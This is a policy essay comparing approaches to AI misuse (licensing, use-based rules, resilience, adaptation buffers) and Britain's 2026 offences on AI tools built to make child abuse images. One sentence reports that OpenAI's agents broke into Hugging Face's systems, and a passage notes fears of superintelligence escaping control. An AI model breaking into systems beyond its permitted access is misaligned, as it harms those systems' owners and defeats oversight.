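Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, criticised the licensing plan by Anderljung and colleagues in his 2023 essay. He argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, has so many uses that nobody can guarantee it will never cause harm. If the law demands such a guarantee, a developer has to keep the model private and let customers use it only through a narrow service such as ChatGPT.

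Howard thinks this would be dangerous if AI became very powerful. People inside the company could still use the full model without those limits, which would give them a huge advantage over everyone else, including the officials supervising them. Outsiders would have strong reasons to steal the weights, bribe employees or seek jobs that gave them access. A rule meant to prevent misuse could therefore leave the model in the control of a few companies and anyone who stole it.

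Howard would regulate use instead. The law normally punishes a person who does harm with a general tool, and leaves the tool's maker alone unless the maker was negligent or contributed directly. A hospital that builds a model into a medical system would have duties that a researcher training the same model would not. Howard would also require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and some connections would need safety checks first. He would have governments protect the infrastructure itself too. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing every such printer would be a big job, but a smaller and less intrusive one than controlling the world's computers.

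The comparison with pens leaves out products that governments check before sale, such as medicines and aircraft. Howard also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. A file on a disk does nothing by itself, but publishing a model's weights makes many later uses possible, and nobody can reverse it. Developers also run models themselves, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were OpenAI's own. Howard could call that a use, but rules on use would then have to cover what developers do in their own laboratories, which is close to regulating development.

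His advice not to rush depended partly on there being plenty of time. He cited an estimate by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK that the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 is below 1%. Progress in the leading models has been roughly twice as fast since April 2024, on the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built. This makes it riskier to plan around the estimate, though it does not refute it.

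### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as comparable to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" technologies. It argues in part that AI will affect jobs slowly because companies take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that this argument does not apply to deliberate misuse, because criminals can use AI without reorganising a company. The danger from misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, which they call resilience.

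Resilience spreads protection across many organisations, so one failure does less damage. Nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous models out of most people's hands, relies on a single barrier. If someone discovers a much cheaper way to train models, that barrier may fail, and a country that has relied on it will have few other defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is computer security. Worms, programs that copy themselves between machines, once caused billions of dollars in damage. Software companies responded by improving browsers and operating systems, testing their code automatically, fixing flaws more reliably and paying outsiders to report them. Programmers also published free tools that find flaws far faster than an unaided person can. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders had fuller access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that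 the change was painful and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

For biological attacks, they recommend defences at the physical steps an attacker must take, which help whether or not the attacker used AI. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, officials can track dangerous materials, and trusted experts can try to get past both to find gaps.

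They do not rule out restrictions on developers, but want stronger reasons for what they call "extraordinary" government action. An intervention is more extraordinary if it responds to predicted harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Their later essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI can justify such action because its dangers may surprise even its developers. Unexpected dangers are also a problem for resilience, since nobody can build a specific defence against an attack they haven't imagined. General preparations, such as disease monitoring and plans for restoring computer systems, would still help.

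Resilience also depends on many poorly defended organisations, such as schools, hospitals, power companies and small government agencies. Governments would have to give them money, warnings and advice. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is bad at this kind of work, which helps to explain why restricting a few AI companies looks attractive. They want the government to get better at it. A less hopeful reader could conclude that nobody would carry out the resilience plan, and that restricting a few companies is the better option even though it is crude.

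### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, takes a position between the two in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to track advanced chips, guard the weights of dangerous models and build in safeguards against misuse. She agrees with much of their diagnosis, including that AI may soon make it much easier for terrorists to attack critical infrastructure or release a new disease, and that society is not ready. But she does not think governments can restrict such capabilities indefinitely.

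Her reason is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb fell in the same way. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains tiny amounts of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

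Toner would instead use the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads, to prepare for what criminals will soon be able to do, as shown by the leading models. For cyber attacks, this could mean training the staff of power and water companies, building the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, governments could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and fund vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as sketches because she is not an expert in either field.

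The time available depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up, which recent estimates put at about four to seven months. The time needed depends on the defence. New criminal laws are one of the slower defences, and Britain provides a recent example. In March 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse images online, discovered a guide to making such images with a mainstream AI model. A law that covers guides of this kind, and the AI tools themselves, received royal assent on 29 April 2026, 37 months later. If lawmakers took as long over some new danger, events could run as follows:

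| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A company finds a dangerous capability in its newest model, and lawmakers start work |
| 4–7 | An open-weight model matches the capability |
| 37 | Lawmakers pass a law against the misuse |

Let L be the lag, D the time needed to prepare a defence, and s the month in which work begins, counted from the capability's first appearance. People are then exposed for:

s + D − L months

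With a lag of six months, the law arrives 0 + 37 − 6 = 31 months late. If someone predicts the capability a year ahead and lawmakers start at once, s is −12 and the law arrives 19 months late. Releasing the open-weight model a year later has the same effect, because L rises from 6 to 18.

Toner recommends both early-warning tests and limited efforts to slow the spread, such as the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private. In this simple calculation, a month of warning is worth as much as a month of delay. Warning restricts nobody, but it is useful only if the forecast is right and someone acts on it.

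Many defences take less time than passing a law. If a software company could fix a flaw and get the fix onto every computer within three months, it would finish three months before the open-weight model arrived. But attackers can learn from a fix where the flaw was, as happened with Firefox, so D has to include the time users take to install the fix.

Some buffers may already have ended. When Toner wrote, OpenAI had reported that several tests indicated its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and she concluded that the buffer for that capability had begun. Open-weight models have had time to catch up. But such tests only indirectly measure what a novice could do in a real laboratory.

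### Britain's offences on AI tools and manuals

Laws on use can also cover tools and instructions made for a particular crime. It was already illegal in Britain to make, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including those made with AI. But according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the law did not forbid AI models that offenders had adapted to make them. The Internet Watch Foundation had found a web page with links to such models, which copied the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse.

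The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating these images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A thing can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so a model's weights can count. If someone downloads an ordinary image model, fine-tunes it to produce abuse images and sends it to another person, the sender has committed the offence by adapting and supplying the model, and the recipient may have committed it by possessing it. The company that published the original model has not committed the offence, because it did not make the model for that use.

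The Act also extends the existing offence of possessing any item containing advice on sexually abusing children to cover advice on making realistic computer-generated images. It creates a similar offence for Scotland.

| | AI tools | Manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply | Possessing |
| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years under the Scottish offence |
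| Defences for individuals | The person had no reason to suspect what the thing was (for possession or supply), or received it unasked and did not keep it too long (for possession) | In Scotland: a legitimate reason, not having read the item or had cause to suspect its contents, or receiving it unasked and not keeping it too long |
| Internet companies | No offence if they only carry the data, or remove it promptly once they know what it is | The same in Scotland |

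The defendant has to prove these defences. Other defences protect police work, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The offences on AI tools and on intimate images both apply to companies as well as individuals, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*.

Neither the offence on AI tools nor the wider offence on manuals was in force in late August 2026, according to the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Most of the Act takes effect only when a minister sets a date. The law firm DWF's guide, *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force*, lists "image generators" under intimate image abuse, so it probably refers to a separate offence aimed at "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people. That offence is closer to the problem Hawkins and colleagues found on model-sharing websites.

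It is too early to tell whether the ban on tools will work. The Internet Watch Foundation found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (*IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*, 2026). The images were already illegal, so banning them had not stopped the growth. Some of the increase may come from better searching.

### Why a narrow ban is easier to justify

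A model adapted to make abuse images has almost no lawful purpose, but fine-tuning, the technique used to adapt it, also helps doctors, artists and thousands of companies. A ban on teaching or publishing the technique would affect all of them, while the small number of offenders it targeted could still learn from existing material. Under the British law, a lecturer can explain how to fine-tune an image model, and a student commits an offence only by using the technique to adapt a model to make abuse images.

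Lawmakers had also already judged the images harmful enough to ban, and British law has covered realistic computer-made ones since 1994. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* discusses what the law punishes when an image shows no real child. The older reason for such laws, that every photograph recorded an actual crime, does not apply to these images. The government replies that offenders often use the likenesses of real children and use the images to groom and blackmail others, and that the images make it harder to identify real victims. Models that copy named victims are much easier to condemn, because their images depict real children.

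Even this ban needed an exception. Developers who checked whether their models could produce abuse images risked prosecution for making them, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). The government therefore decided to let ministers authorise AI companies and child-protection charities to run such tests. A ban on a general technique would need far more exceptions, and officials would have to decide who should get them.

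The manuals offence is harder to defend than the ban on tools, because it punishes people for having information. Such laws can go too far. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a bill by Senator Dianne Feinstein would have criminalised sharing any bomb-making information on the internet. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. Britain's offence has no such requirement, so a researcher or journalist with a manual has to rely on the legal defences. But it covers a much narrower subject than chemistry or machine learning, and few people have an innocent reason to keep advice on abusing children.

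### When punishment comes too late

Criminal law works badly against people whom the police cannot find or arrest. The British offence on tools covers acts abroad by British nationals and organisations, but it is much harder to use against a foreigner who posts a model from another country. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that nobody can detect misuse of a model, or verify what it is used for, when it runs on someone's own hardware. This is too strong if it means no offender will be caught, since police can search a suspect's computer and trace what the person buys, sells or sends. But they will usually have to learn of the crime by some means other than monitoring the model.

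Lawsuits have a further limit, because people cannot pay more than they own. Suppose someone with $100,000 takes a 1% risk of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million:

0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

Even if this person is certain to be caught and sued, the expected payment is only $1,000:

0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000

The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives this person little reason to be careful. Prison is a stronger threat, except to a terrorist who expects to die, but neither penalty can undo a pandemic.

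Supporters of use-based regulation may reply that it can apply before harm occurs. Howard would require checks before anyone connects AI to the most sensitive infrastructure. A DNA company that screens orders can stop a dangerous purchase without knowing which AI model the customer used, if any. Screening works best when every supplier takes part, because an attacker needs only one that does not. Benchtop DNA printers could weaken screening by letting people make DNA themselves instead of ordering it.

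Toner accepts that defences may also take longer to build than the lag allows. A new method could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving no time to prepare, or power companies could find their security too hard to overhaul in time. If several threats arrived together within a few years, she would not "particularly like our chances". She still prefers adaptation because she expects indefinite restriction to fail as well, and to take away more freedom.

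Some people reply that defenders will always have better models than attackers, because the leading models stay ahead. Toner thinks this will help in some cases. A better model could find and fix flaws before a weaker one exploits them. But even if a model designs a vaccine in a day, people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it, and a small hospital may have nobody to install the software that would protect it.

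Preparation also makes a temporary restriction easier to justify, because the delay then has a purpose. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends adaptation as a complement to controls on development, and defines it as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. The co-authors include Lennart Heim, who has argued for governing compute, and Markus Anderljung, who proposed licences for frontier developers.

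### The risks each side has in mind

Much of the disagreement comes from people worrying about different things. Howard's greatest fear is that a few companies or governments will control a technology powerful enough to dominate everyone else. From that point of view, wide access looks like protection, even if some people misuse it. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about cyber and biological attacks, but also about governments gaining permanent power over what people may build and publish.

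Toner criticises the part of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan that is meant to keep terrorists and other malicious people from ever getting AI capable of catastrophic harm. If one successful attack could kill millions, a defence that stops most attacks may not be enough. Toner shares this fear, but doubts anyone can keep a given level of capability scarce for more than a few years.

MIRI's researchers fear that a superintelligent system could escape human control. Laws on use would do little in that case, because there might be no offender to punish and no time to learn from the first disaster. Toner says her argument does not cover this danger. People have long experience of criminals getting better tools, but no experience of living with machines more capable than themselves. She also thinks chip controls make more sense when the aim is to limit who can train the most advanced models.

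In her experience, many people who call for nonproliferation worry at least as much about AI takeover as about terrorists, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. They often expect AI to advance so fast that the restrictions would matter only briefly. When she presses them, some turn out to want what she wants, such as a delay of a year or two before an open release, so that defenders get the new capability first.
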